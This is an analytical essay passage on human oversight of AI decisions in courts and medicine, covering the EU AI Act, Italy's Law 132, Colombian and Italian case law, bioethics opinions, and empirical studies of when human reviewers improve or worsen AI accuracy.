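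The drafters wrote a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. Under Article 14(5), reproduced by the data protection firm DATUREX, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law may waive the second check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Still, Article 14 requires more human confirmation for a face match than for a case in which someone could lose her home.

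Under the duty about automation bias, as worded by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the system need only enable overseers to stay aware of this "possible tendency", not to resist it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, object that this puts the duty mainly on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also expect it to be hard to enforce. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but it can't do much about a judge's heavy workload. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that there are still no clear standards for when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system well enough.

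Providers and deployers who break these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with lower ceilings for small firms. Each country decides how far to fine its public authorities, so a court may face no fine. The Act also gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the part AI played. Anyone can complain to the market surveillance authority, but none of these measures overturns a ruling.

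These duties don't yet apply to courts. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The EU published it on 24 July, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* says it took effect on 27 July. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for Annex III systems, which include those for courts. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says that the Omnibus also clarifies a grace period for existing systems. Some tools that courts buy before December 2027 may therefore be exempt for longer. The wording of *Article 14* has not changed.

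### Italy's Law 132

Italy's parliament legislated more directly in Law 132 (*Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025), which took effect on 10 October 2025. Article 1 promotes the use of AI "in una dimensione antropocentrica" (in a human-centred way). Article 3 requires developers and users of general-purpose systems to respect human autonomy and decision-making power and to ensure human oversight and intervention.

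Under Article 3(5), the law creates no new duties beyond those in the AI Act for AI systems and general-purpose models. This seems to undercut the articles that follow. The wording is unclear, but the most sensible reading is probably that Article 3(5) protects companies from extra Italian requirements for their products, while the later articles bind the people who use them.

Article 13 covers the intellectual professions, the Italian term for occupations such as law, accountancy and engineering. Professionals may use AI only for instrumental and supporting activities, and human intellectual work must predominate in the service they provide. They must also tell clients which AI systems they use, in clear, simple and exhaustive language.

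It's hard to know what "prevail" means because Article 13 provides no way to measure it. The roofer's first lawyer, who read the file and formed her own estimate before opening the tool, surely complies, and her colleague who pasted the score into a template surely doesn't. But if a third lawyer spends an hour thinking about a letter and the tool wrote nine-tenths of it, her work prevails by hours but not by words. A better measure would be whether she settled the points on which the advice depends.

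Article 13 also provides no penalty, so a client would have to rely on older remedies, such as a negligence claim or a complaint to the bar. The civil code already requires these professionals to perform their work personally and lets them use assistants only under their own direction and responsibility. Article 13 extends much the same idea to software but doesn't mention responsibility.

Article 14 of the same law allows AI in public administration only to support official decisions, and the person who decides remains "l'unica responsabile", solely responsible, for the measure and the procedure. The welfare office whose software made discretionary awards without any official opening a file would break this rule even if it paid everyone correctly. The rule can be harsh, though, because an official who had no say in buying the software and no time to check it is still formally responsible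 for whatever it produces.

Article 15 contains the *riserva umana* proper, which always reserves to the magistrate every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing the ruling. A judge would therefore break the rule by letting a system decide which witness to believe, even if she wrote the ruling herself. The rule also applies to public prosecutors, who count as magistrates in Italy. A parallel provision leaves medical decisions to doctors.

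If the tenant's judge breaks Article 15, the article doesn't make the ruling void. Under the code of civil procedure, a judgment without the judge's signature is void even if nobody appeals in time, but there is no such rule for one that the judge signed without reading. The tenant could appeal on the ground that the ruling's reasons are defective, but only if the machine's reasons are bad. She could also report the judge, since magistrates commit a disciplinary offence if they improperly hand their tasks to others, although the drafters of that rule were thinking of delegation to people. Law 132 gives the government a year to adopt decrees that include fines for breaches of the AI Act and rules on proof in civil claims, but its instructions for those decrees don't mention breaches of Article 13 or 15.

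### The argument over the human reserve

Italian lawyers were arguing about a human reserve before Law 132. In 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, sided with teachers whom a ministry's algorithm had assigned to schools far from home. In a second ruling that year, it held that public bodies may use algorithms only with a human contribution that can check, validate or refute the automatic decision. This requires more than a human's presence, but an official who approves everything could still count as validating the decisions.

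One dispute about courts is whether only ordinary legislation reserves decisions to human judges. If so, parliament could end the reservation by repealing Article 15. Maffei argues that the constitution already contains it, because people have the right to defend themselves before a judge designated in advance by law, which in her view undoubtedly means a human judge. She wonders whether the text may one day have to say so. The drafters in 1947 certainly imagined human judges, but they had no other kind to consider, so it is less clear that they meant to exclude one.

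Maffei's argument from Article 101, under which judges are subject only to the law, is more interesting. Italy has no doctrine of binding precedent, so judges may depart from what other judges have decided. A system built largely from past rulings could push judges towards following them, and so constrain judges in a way the constitution doesn't allow. But Italian judges have long worked with official summaries of the supreme court's rulings, which also encourage them to follow past decisions. Maffei needs to explain why software is worse. One reason may be that judges can't see which rulings shaped its answer.

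De Robbio (2026), in *L'intelligenza artificiale e il lavoro del giudice*, treats Law 132 as a new test of the same article. He counts legal research and databases run by AI among the risks to judicial independence, and warns against combining AI with a growing emphasis on productivity. This seems right to me, and both problems can arise even when a judge complies with Article 15. If the database never shows her a ruling that favours tenants, she can assess the law by herself and still get it wrong. If her superiors expect forty rulings a week because the software makes that possible, she may not have time for the judgment that the law reserves to her.

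Article 15 is meant to keep judges independent of AI, but it also gives the executive control over which AI they can use. Until the AI Act is fully in force, the Ministry of Justice authorises the testing and use of AI in the ordinary courts, after consulting the two national AI authorities. The Omnibus has presumably extended this arrangement by postponing the Act. Two days before the law took effect, the judges' governing council, the CSM, adopted its *Raccomandazioni sull'uso dell'intelligenza artificiale nell'amministrazione della giustizia* (2025), which rest on legality, transparency, proportionality and autonomy in decision-making. Because these are only recommendations, they do not change the ministry's powers.

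Criminal lawyers have a further reason to care about how the judge reaches her decision. Canzio (2026), in *Indagini e giudizio fra regolamento (UE) 2024/1689 (AI Act)*, starts from the fair trial, in which the parties produce and test evidence in dialogue with each other. If a system assesses the evidence outside that dialogue, the defence can't cross-examine the system, and having a human sign the decision doesn't solve this problem. Benedetta Galgani, whom the council heard before adopting its recommendations, doubts how well the new law can govern AI in the courts. Galgani (2026), in *Il legislatore italiano dinanzi all'IA nel cd. “dominio Giustizia”*, describes the law as being in a transitional phase, with deep uncertainty about what it means and how to apply it.

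### What Italian courts have punished

Italian courts have so far dealt with lawyers who misused AI, mostly under older rules. Faini describes four decisions from 2025. In March, a Florence court considered a filing that cited nonexistent supreme court rulings. An assistant had got them from ChatGPT without the lead lawyer's knowledge. The court disapproved of the failure to check them but found neither bad faith nor gross negligence.

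Courts became stricter about AI-assisted filings in September. A Turin court described an AI-assisted challenge to a payment order as a jumble of abstract and largely irrelevant citations, with no concrete claims about the case. It ordered the party to pay €500 to each opponent, plus costs. A court in Latina rejected a boilerplate filing written with AI and without proper human control, and ordered payments of €1,000 to the other side and €1,000 to a public fund. The Latina court ruled on 23 September, the day the president signed Law 132.

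In October an administrative court in Lombardy heard the case of a pupil whose school had made her repeat a year. Her lawyer had cited rulings on unrelated subjects and blamed AI research tools. The court held that whoever signs a filing is responsible for it, even if assistants or AI helped prepare it, and sent a copy of its judgment to the Milan bar for possible disciplinary action.

These decisions are about who remains responsible for a filing. The lawyers got into trouble because their filings were bad, and a lawyer who submitted an accurate AI draft unread would probably have escaped notice. The Turin case comes closest to enforcing the rule that judgment is reserved to people, since the filing's main fault was that nobody had applied the law to the client's situation. In Turin and Latina, the party had to pay and would then have to recover the money from the lawyer who had failed to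 think the case through. No published ruling seems yet to have set aside a judgment because a judge broke Article 15.

### Colombia's route

In January 2023 a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, was deciding whether a health insurer had to waive the fees for an autistic child's therapy. He asked ChatGPT, among other things, whether an autistic minor was exempt from such fees, and he included the answers in his ruling in the child's favour. Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in judgment T-323 of August 2024.

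The court asked whether the judge had violated due process by letting the tool replace him. It concluded that he hadn't, because he had reasoned his way to a decision before consulting the tool. The court also set out principles for judges who use AI, including transparency, responsibility, privacy, verification and the rule that AI must not replace human rationality. It ordered the body that administers the judiciary to issue guidelines, which that body did in December 2024.

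Tomás López (2025), in *Juzgar sin alma*, presents as an ideal for Spain a "humanist" digital justice in which the person, not the algorithm, has the leading role in judging. A litigant can't do much with that ideal, but in Colombia due process is a fundamental right, and people can ask another judge to set aside a ruling that violates it. A tenant there who could show that a machine had decided her case would have a ground for challenging the ruling itself, even if its reasons were good, without waiting for a regulator to fine the software company.

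The Colombian court's reliance on the order of events is questionable. A judge can easily write that she had decided before she opened ChatGPT, and the claim is difficult to check. A judge can also consult the tool before she finishes deciding and still judge for herself, as the roofer's first lawyer did when she revised her estimate after the tool led her back to an email. A judge who went back to a tenant's evidence in the same way would judge the case better for it.

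## What does the principle ask of doctors who use AI?

Defenders of human judgment often turn to medicine because a clinical decision combines tasks that software does well with others that it may not do at all. A doctor needs technical knowledge of the disease and its treatments. She also has to choose a treatment that suits the particular patient, whose priorities may differ from hers. And she owes him a legal duty of care, so he can demand an account if she decides carelessly.

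Medicine differs from the courts because the patient takes part in the decision. A tenant can't decide her own court case, but a patient who can think clearly may refuse any treatment his doctor proposes. The rule that a human must decide is therefore ambiguous in a hospital. The doctor decides which treatments are medically reasonable and which one to recommend, and the patient decides whether to accept it. An argument for protecting one of these decisions from AI may not apply to the other.

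### The Italian committee and its "epistemic discontinuity"

Italy's National Bioethics Committee approved an opinion on AI and the care relationship on 27 February 2026, with one abstention, according to a press release from the Comitato Nazionale per la Bioetica (2026). *Relazione di cura, consenso informato e responsabilità nell'era dell'intelligenza artificiale* (Comitato Nazionale per la Bioetica, 2026) describes AI as more than a new tool, calling it a "netta discontinuità epistemica e organizzativa", a sharp break in medical knowledge and in the organisation of medicine.

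The committee uses this phrase once, in its introduction, and doesn't define it. A bioethicist interprets it more fully in the Catholic daily Avvenire's *IA in sanità, il medico non perda la capacità di giudizio* (2026). He takes the phrase to mean that clinical knowledge now comes from computation on population data as well as from meeting the patient. He writes that statistics deals in averages, and that what holds for a thousand similar patients may not hold for this one. *Intelligenza artificiale e pratica medica* (Buzi, 2025) describes the older method, in which the doctor starts from the signs and symptoms that the patient describes or that she finds when examining him, and works backwards to the cause.

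Doctors relied on population data long before AI, so the break is less sharp than this contrast suggests. Every drug trial reports results for a group, and a doctor who prescribes the drug assumes that her patient resembles that group. *Artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Sablone, Bellino et al., 2024) gives a better account of what has changed by comparing AI output with clinical guidelines, which also come from studies of many people. A doctor can read the studies behind a guideline and work out whether it fits her case. If the trials excluded everyone over 75, she knows to be careful with a patient of 78. An opaque AI system may give her a recommendation without any way to tell whose data produced it.

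If that is the difference, better documentation would remove part of it. The Comitato Nazionale per la Bioetica wants manufacturers to disclose what a system is for, how well it should perform, where it may fail and what kind of data it was trained on. It doesn't expect doctors to follow every step of the computation, and it points out that complex human decisions don't break down into transparent steps either. A doctor needs to know how reliable the system is, when its advice may be unsuitable and what clinically meaningful reasons there are for a recommendation.

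The committee insists on its main point, that AI supplies results, suggestions and correlations but the final decision remains a human act. Maurizio Mori, a member who voted for the opinion but attached a critical note, complains that such statements are merely exhortations. He responds to the committee's warning that AI is not infallible by asking who is. He also recalls that people once expected steamships and trains to supplement sails and horses, not replace them. The transport comparison is weak evidence about doctors, but Mori is right that the committee asserts the doctor's final say more than it argues for it.

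Three months later, the Italian Committee for Bioethics was more specific in a joint opinion with Portugal's National Council of Ethics for the Life Sciences and the Spanish Bioethics Committee. *Liability in AI-Driven Healthcare* (2026) describes a doctor whose AI system is certified as highly accurate and flags a tumour without giving reasons. If she disagrees and is wrong, she may face a claim that she can't pass on to the manufacturer, so her safest course is always to agree. The three bodies therefore want to replace the "human in the loop" with a "Human-in-the-Reasoning", who gets enough explanation to challenge the system as she would a colleague.

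This is clearly better than having a doctor merely approve outputs, provided the explanations are accurate. She could be more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis if it comes with a fluent explanation than if it comes with none.

### What Law 132 says about healthcare

Article 7 of Italy's Law 132, as published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale, treats AI as support for prevention, diagnosis, treatment and the choice of therapy. The decision is "sempre rimessa agli esercenti la professione medica" (always left to members of the medical profession). Article 10 sets up a national AI platform for healthcare, which may give doctors only non-binding suggestions. The law also forbids using AI to restrict access to care on discriminatory grounds, and requires AI systems used in healthcare, and their data, to be checked and updated periodically.

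Read literally, Article 7 leaves the choice of therapy to doctors, which would be strange in a country where patients can refuse treatment. It makes sense as a rule that doctors, rather than machines, must make any decisions the patient doesn't make.

Article 7 leaves the decision to the doctor but doesn't mention responsibility. The three committees summarise the law as also leaving ultimate responsibility with the professional, which goes beyond the article's wording. Like the rule for judges, the article sets no penalty for a doctor who confirms forty readings without looking at the scans.

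Article 7 also gives patients a right to know about the use of AI. It doesn't specify who must tell them, when, or in how much detail, which makes it vaguer than the law's rule for lawyers.

### What should the doctor tell the patient?

The Comitato Nazionale per la Bioetica says that, at a minimum, a patient should be told that the doctor is using AI, what part it plays in the diagnosis or recommendation, and that its results are probabilities that can be wrong. If AI supports the diagnosis, the committee wants the patient to give specific consent, because the system affects the clinical decision. If it only assists or monitors an ongoing treatment, consent mainly concerns the treatment as a whole. This distinction will be hard to apply in practice, since a monitoring system that detects a relapse has come very close to making a diagnosis.

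The committee admits that patients often consent by signing a form that is too long, incomplete or unintelligible, and adding a paragraph about algorithms could easily make it worse. Sablone and colleagues would tell patients about the opaque aspects of AI as well as its benefits, then let them decide whether it is used in their care. This goes further than Article 7, which gives patients a right to know about AI but not a right to care without it. Patients can refuse a scan altogether, but the hospital may be unable to produce one without the AI software.

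Chinese law starts from a general duty to inform and has no special rule about AI. Zhang (2026), in *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China*, explains that Article 1219 of the Civil Code sets two levels of this duty. Doctors must always explain the patient's condition and the medical measures. For surgery and for special examinations or treatments, they must also explain the risks and alternatives and obtain explicit consent. If explaining these things to the patient is impossible or inappropriate, they turn to his close relatives instead. This last rule could matter a great deal when a patient would accept a shorter life but his children would not.

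Zhang argues that a doctor who uses AI must explain both her own recommendation and the AI's, including why she adopted or rejected the AI's. If a system recommends one cancer treatment and the doctor prefers another, she could satisfy the Italian committee's three minimum points by saying that she uses a system, that it suggests treatments, and that it is sometimes wrong. Under Zhang's approach, she would also have to say that it disagreed with her. Most patients would want to know that, just as they would want to know if a second doctor disagreed.

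Asking so much of doctors has drawbacks. Zhang warns that a doctor who can't explain the system's logic may become an "echo of the algorithm", passing on advice she doesn't understand. She may also protect herself by reciting every technical detail and possible risk, until the patient understands so little that his consent is invalid. Zhang wants the duty to vary with what the system does, and distinguishes tools that carry out fixed instructions, advisers that make suggestions, collaborators that work through the decision with the doctor, and autonomous systems that can complete the whole process under certain conditions. China already classifies medical devices, largely by risk, but these classes give doctors little guidance on what to tell a patient.

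An Australian test that Zhang discusses may be more practical than either a fixed minimum or a list of types. Under this test, doctors must disclose information that would matter to an ordinary patient or to the particular patient they are treating. A system's disagreement with the doctor would clearly matter, but the use of software to sharpen the image probably wouldn't, unless the patient had asked about it.

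Zhang also describes a Chinese case in which surgeons removed a fatty lump near a patient's eye and left him with a drooping eyelid. The treatment was appropriate, but the court found for the patient because the hospital hadn't warned him of the specific risk, so he had lost the chance to decide. A technically correct decision can therefore wrong a patient who wasn't given a real choice.

### A patient who puts independence first

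Suppose a 78-year-old retired bus driver lives alone and has a cancer that doctors can slow but not cure. An AI model compares two treatments and recommends the stronger one because patients survive longer on it.

| | Stronger treatment | Milder treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Average survival | 30 months | 24 months |
| Chance of losing the ability to live alone | 50% | 10% |
| Average months of living independently | 15 | 21.6 |

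For simplicity, assume that patients who lose their independence lose it at once and live as long as the others. The stronger treatment then gives him six more months of life on average, but 6.6 fewer months of independence. Which is better depends on how he values a month in full-time care. If he values it at a fraction *w* of a month at home, the stronger treatment is worth 15 + 15*w* months at home and the milder one 21.6 + 2.4*w*. The two are equal when *w* is about 0.52. Above that, the stronger treatment is better for him, and below it, the milder one is.

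The model's answer is factually correct about which treatment prolongs life most, but the patient may be asking a different question. His doctor has to notice this. She should also check whether the percentages apply to him, because nerve damage from his diabetes might make the stronger treatment riskier than it is for the average patient. She should ask what he means by independence. If he mostly wants to keep visiting his brother, a daily carer might preserve what matters to him. If he dreads care homes because his wife died in a bad one, he may want to see another before he decides. There may also be options that the model didn't compare, such as a lower dose of the stronger drug. She can then recommend something and explain why, and he can turn it down.

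The hospital could give the model the patient's own values. If he puts a month in care at 0.3 of a month at home, the milder treatment scores higher, at 22.3 to 19.5, and the model can do that calculation as well as a person can. It could also ask him about his brother and his wife, possibly for longer than a doctor who has ten minutes. So the common complaint that AI uses only averages applies to badly designed systems and doesn't show that the doctor must make the decision.

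A defender of the doctor might answer that the patient has no value of *w* to look up. The Italian committee holds a relational view of autonomy, on which people develop their ability to choose through their relationships, including the one with their doctor. This seems true of many patients, who work out what they want by talking about it. However, it shows that the patient needs a good conversation, and the defender still has to explain why it must be with a human. Both a doctor and a model can also steer the patient. A doctor who begins with the extra six months may get a different answer from one who begins with the care home, and a model that always begins in the same place would push thousands of patients the same way.

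Mori thinks the relational view gives the doctor too much power. The committee lists the doctor's professional autonomy and the protection of the patient among the priorities of consent in the digital age, and Mori asks whom the patient needs protection from, "himself and his own consent?" He cites Italy's Law 219 of 2017, which bases the care relationship on informed consent, and he adds "and on nothing else". But the sentence he cites also describes consent as where the patient's autonomy meets the doctor's competence, professional autonomy and responsibility. The same law lets patients refuse treatment, but not demand treatment that goes against good clinical practice. The bus driver can refuse the stronger treatment even if his doctor thinks that is a mistake, but he can't make her prescribe a useless one.

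Mori himself has high hopes for AI that predicts what patients want. He thinks P4, a proposed personalised model that would predict a patient's wishes from information such as his own writing, could help at the end of life. The idea is most attractive when the patient is unconscious, because somebody has to guess his wishes and relatives are not very good at it. In a 2006 review of earlier studies, *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*, David Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives predicted patients' choices correctly about 68% of the time.

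While the bus driver is awake, though, even a perfect prediction that he would say yes is no substitute for asking him. This is a good reason to reserve the final choice for a human, but that human is the patient rather than the doctor.

The doctor's own claim to decide needs another basis, and Avvenire's bioethicist appeals to *prudentia*, the virtue of applying general knowledge to a single case and accepting the risk of doing so. He argues that no algorithm can have it, because it is the act of one person who takes responsibility for another. This is again the argument about answering for reasons. As with judges, it allows the model to propose the treatment as long as the doctor could defend that treatment to the bus driver.

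### Is empathy part of the decision?

In *The Warmth of Medicine*, Yang and Liu (2026) give a more concrete reason for keeping doctors. They work at a Shanghai hospital and describe a patient with advanced cancer who wakes from a doze and murmurs, "Why am I still alive?" They write that AI may find the optimal treatment but can't understand that patient's despair, and that a doctor without empathy can't help people accept what is happening and take part in decisions.

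Yang and Liu also report a study in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's answers to patients' questions over doctors' answers in 78.6% of evaluations. The evaluators rated the chatbot's answers as empathetic or very empathetic 45.1% of the time, against 4.6% for the doctors' answers. Yang and Liu reply that most research of this kind uses single text exchanges, with outside raters or actors in place of real patients, so it is weak evidence about a doctor who has treated someone for two years and has to give him bad news in person. The criticism is fair, but it also means nobody has shown that doctors are better in those situations.

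A doctor's empathy can improve a decision or be part of the patient's care, but neither role shows that the doctor must make the decision. If the bus driver's voice changes when his doctor mentions a care home, and she therefore asks about his wife, her empathy has improved the decision. A system that noticed the same change and asked the same question would have improved it equally. If she sits with him after the bad news, her empathy is part of his care. It may matter to him more than anything else she does that day, but the hospital could provide that care no matter who chose the treatment, and nurses often already do.

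Mental health is the most plausible exception, because the relationship between therapist and patient is a large part of the treatment. A therapist deciding whether to challenge a patient or stay silent is already treating him. The Comitato Nazionale per la Bioetica has serious doubts about replacing people with AI in this field, though it accepts that apps can help where care is hard to get.

Empathy also takes time. Law 219 counts the time a doctor spends communicating with a patient as time spent on care. If a tool saves her ten minutes on each scan and the hospital lets her spend them talking to patients, a humanist should want her to use it. If the hospital uses those minutes to schedule more patients, the tool has made her work less humane, even though she still makes every decision.

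### When the doctor makes the result worse

The principle looks least attractive when the AI is more accurate than the doctor, because a patient whose tumour is missed gets little comfort from knowing that a person made the decision. Suppose a system misreads 30 scans in every 1,000. A doctor checks them all and overrules it 50 times, rightly in 10 cases and wrongly in 40. Her final say has raised the number of misread scans from 30 to 60. Whether doctors really do this is a question for trials of human oversight.

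Avoiding AI can also harm patients, and Avvenire's bioethicist writes that giving it up would be a fault. Sablone and colleagues observe that fear of liability pushes doctors towards standard care, so they may reject good AI advice and harm their patients. The three national committees concede that if relying on AI promotes patients' health, "it is problematic to have AI-resistant practitioners". They consider two standards of care, one that merely accepts AI and one that includes it. Under the second, a doctor who ignored a good tool might fall short, but the committees still want humans working with the tool. That requirement doesn't help the patients in the example, whose doctor used the tool and harmed them by overruling it.

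One option is to separate reading the scan from choosing the treatment. The choice of treatment depends heavily on what the bus driver wants from the rest of his life, but whether he has a tumour does not, so scan reading should be judged almost entirely on accuracy. Somebody still has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each tumour found, but a hospital can do that in advance. On this approach, a system that did better alone could read scans alone, while patients and doctors kept the choice of treatment.

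Neither the committees nor the Italian parliament goes that far. The committees recommend that human professionals always make the final decisions on both diagnosis and treatment. But they allow highly reliable systems some autonomy in well-defined settings, under constant human oversight, which might mean auditing a sample of scans. Article 7 allows less autonomy, because it includes diagnosis among the processes in which a doctor must always make the decision.

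The bus driver might prefer the system's reading without the doctor's corrections. He has a better case for this than a tenant who wants a machine to settle her dispute, because the reading concerns his own body, while the tenant's dispute also affects her landlord. Article 7 gives him a right to know that the hospital used AI, but not a right to have the hospital leave the doctor out.

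## Does human oversight improve decisions in practice?

Human oversight tends to improve decisions when the overseer is better at the task than the tool, and to make them worse when the tool is better, as with the imagined doctor who raised the number of misread scans from 30 to 60. Advocates of human control usually have the first situation in mind, but the second becomes more common as tools improve.

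Most experiments compare people who have AI advice with people who don't, which shows whether the AI helps the human. To learn whether the human improves the AI's decisions, researchers also have to measure the AI alone, and few do. A hospital can therefore cite an excellent trial of "doctors with AI" without knowing what the doctors contributed. Posner's experiments don't test human oversight either, because his judges and models decided separately.

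### When does overriding help?

Suppose a tool is right with probability *a*, and a reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and overturns a share *w* of its correct answers. Accuracy after review is *a* + *c*(1 − *a*) − *wa*, so the review raises accuracy only if *c*(1 − *a*) is greater than *wa*.

Suppose the tool is right 95% of the time, and the reviewer corrects 40% of its errors and overturns 3% of its correct answers. In 1,000 cases, she corrects 20 of the tool's 50 errors but overturns about 28 of its 950 correct answers, so accuracy falls from 95% to about 94.2%. Correct answers outnumber errors by nineteen to one, so a reviewer can look good, catching many errors and seldom overturning correct answers, and still add more errors than she removes.

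The same reviewer would have these effects on other tools:

| Tool's accuracy | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Correct answers lost per 1,000 cases | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 24 | 85.6% |
| 90% | 40 | 27 | 91.3% |
| 95% | 20 | 28.5 | 94.2% |
| 99% | 4 | 29.7 | 96.4% |

Her review raises accuracy if the tool is right less than about 93% of the time (*c* divided by *c* + *w*) and lowers it if the tool is better than that. Accuracy after review still rises as the tool improves, so a hospital that tracked only its final results would see steady improvement and might never notice that the tool had become more accurate without her.

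If there are only two possible answers, an employer can tell whether a reviewer helps by checking whether more than half of her overrides are right. In the 95% example, only about 20 in 48 are. This test treats all errors as equally bad, which they often aren't. If missing a tumour is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a reviewer who only adds suspicious findings helps as long as more than one in eleven of them is real.

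### What do the experiments find on average?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. On average, the combinations beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

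That average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe shows the difference. It had two tasks, and the AI alone was right 73% of the time in both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. To get from 73% to 90%, they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every 100 pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI, which seems likely.

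Most of these systems were older than today's generative AI, but studies of generative AI show a similar pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which had been in the first analysis. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again fell short of whichever was better alone, this time by 0.35.

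The second figure is less reliable than the first. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in *AutoAnalysis* included a measurement of how the AI performed alone. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Both analyses mix different kinds of tasks, so their results can't be used to predict the effect in a particular hospital or court. Still, both suggest that adding a human to a good tool can make performance worse.

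### Judges with risk scores

The best field evidence from courts comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release someone on a signed promise to return or to demand cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases there. A simple scoring system, the Public Safety Assessment, used each person's age and criminal history to estimate the risk that they would miss court or commit a new crime, and a formula turned the scores into a recommendation. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation.

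A decision counted as mistaken if the judge released someone who then missed court or reoffended, or demanded bail from someone who would have done neither. Seeing the recommendation made no detectable difference to the rate of mistakes. It didn't change the decisions much either, since the judge agreed with the recommendation in about 76% of cases when she saw it and 70% when she didn't.

No court used the score without a judge, and nobody can observe how a person would have behaved if the judge had released them instead of setting bail. The researchers therefore calculated the best and worst results the score could have had, given the data. Even with this cautious approach, using the score alone would have led to more unnecessary demands for bail than the judge made. Llama 3, an open language model they gave the same facts, would also have led to more.

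Whether the judge does better than the score overall depends on how bad an unnecessary demand for bail is. For violent crime, her decisions did better if such a demand was at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who went on to commit a violent offence. For missed court dates, it had to be at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then missed a hearing, so a reader who considers those two errors equally bad can't tell from this study whether to prefer the judge or the score.

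This is the most encouraging result for human judges in this section, because a judge with the final say protected people from a tool's harsh recommendations. It is less encouraging for decision support, since the judge did just as well without the tool. Ben-Michael and colleagues present the results as an illustration of their method with interim data, and Llama 3 is too old to be good evidence about current models. The study also defines "mistaken" narrowly. If a judge expects a single mother to miss a hearing but releases her so that she doesn't lose her children, the study would count that as an error.

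Elsewhere, judges have used the same freedom differently. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often overrode recommendations to release people, and were often harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same score. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in criminal justice, concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. With these scores, judges seem at least as likely to carry on as before as to rubber-stamp the recommendations, which is what critics often worry about.

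### Doctors with wrong advice

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, overseers are meant to stay aware of automation bias, which is easier to find in medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the most experienced were right 46% of the time and the least experienced 20%.

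The most experienced radiologists corrected 46% of the wrong suggestions, which is better than the reviewer in the worked example. But they gave a wrong rating in about 18% of the cases where the suggestion was right. At those rates, according to the override formula, they would improve a tool's accuracy only if it was right less than about 72% of the time. The experiment was small and artificial. It also had no group that rated the mammograms without suggestions, so it doesn't show how much the wrong suggestions worsened the ratings.

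*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably this means the odds). Wrong advice pushed accuracy well below what they achieved without AI advice. The article also states that non-specialists and junior trainees accept wrong output more often, and that people defer more when an answer is hard to check.

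Automation bias by itself can't make reviewed decisions less accurate than the tool's own. A doctor who accepts every answer the tool gives corrects none of its errors and overturns none of its correct answers, so accuracy stays the same. But her own judgment contributes nothing, even in cases she would have got right alone. Needless overrides are a separate problem that needs a different remedy, and a hospital that warns its doctors against trusting AI may reduce automation bias but increase needless overrides.

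Training doesn't seem to solve this. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a randomised trial in which wrong advice from a language model still misled doctors who had trained in AI literacy. But *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors with such training benefit more from AI. Both may be true, since a course can teach doctors to ask a model good questions without teaching them to recognise its wrong answers.

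Doctors also ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Those doctors scored 76% on a measure of diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to Sánchez, so the doctors who could use it had much better answers available and mostly didn't use them. They didn't have to consult the model or review its answers, so this wasn't quite a test of oversight. Written cases also favor a model because someone has already selected the relevant facts.

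*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the gain. This makes it hard for hospitals to decide which doctors should have such a tool, because those who benefit most from advice are often the least able to reject it when it is bad.

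Oversight looked better in a randomised trial in which general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical language model from Google. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that the cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. In one, AMIE reported an abnormality of the heart muscle that the scan report didn't explicitly mention. The cardiologists caught most such errors, and their assessments with AMIE contained fewer errors overall and were preferred more often than those made without it.

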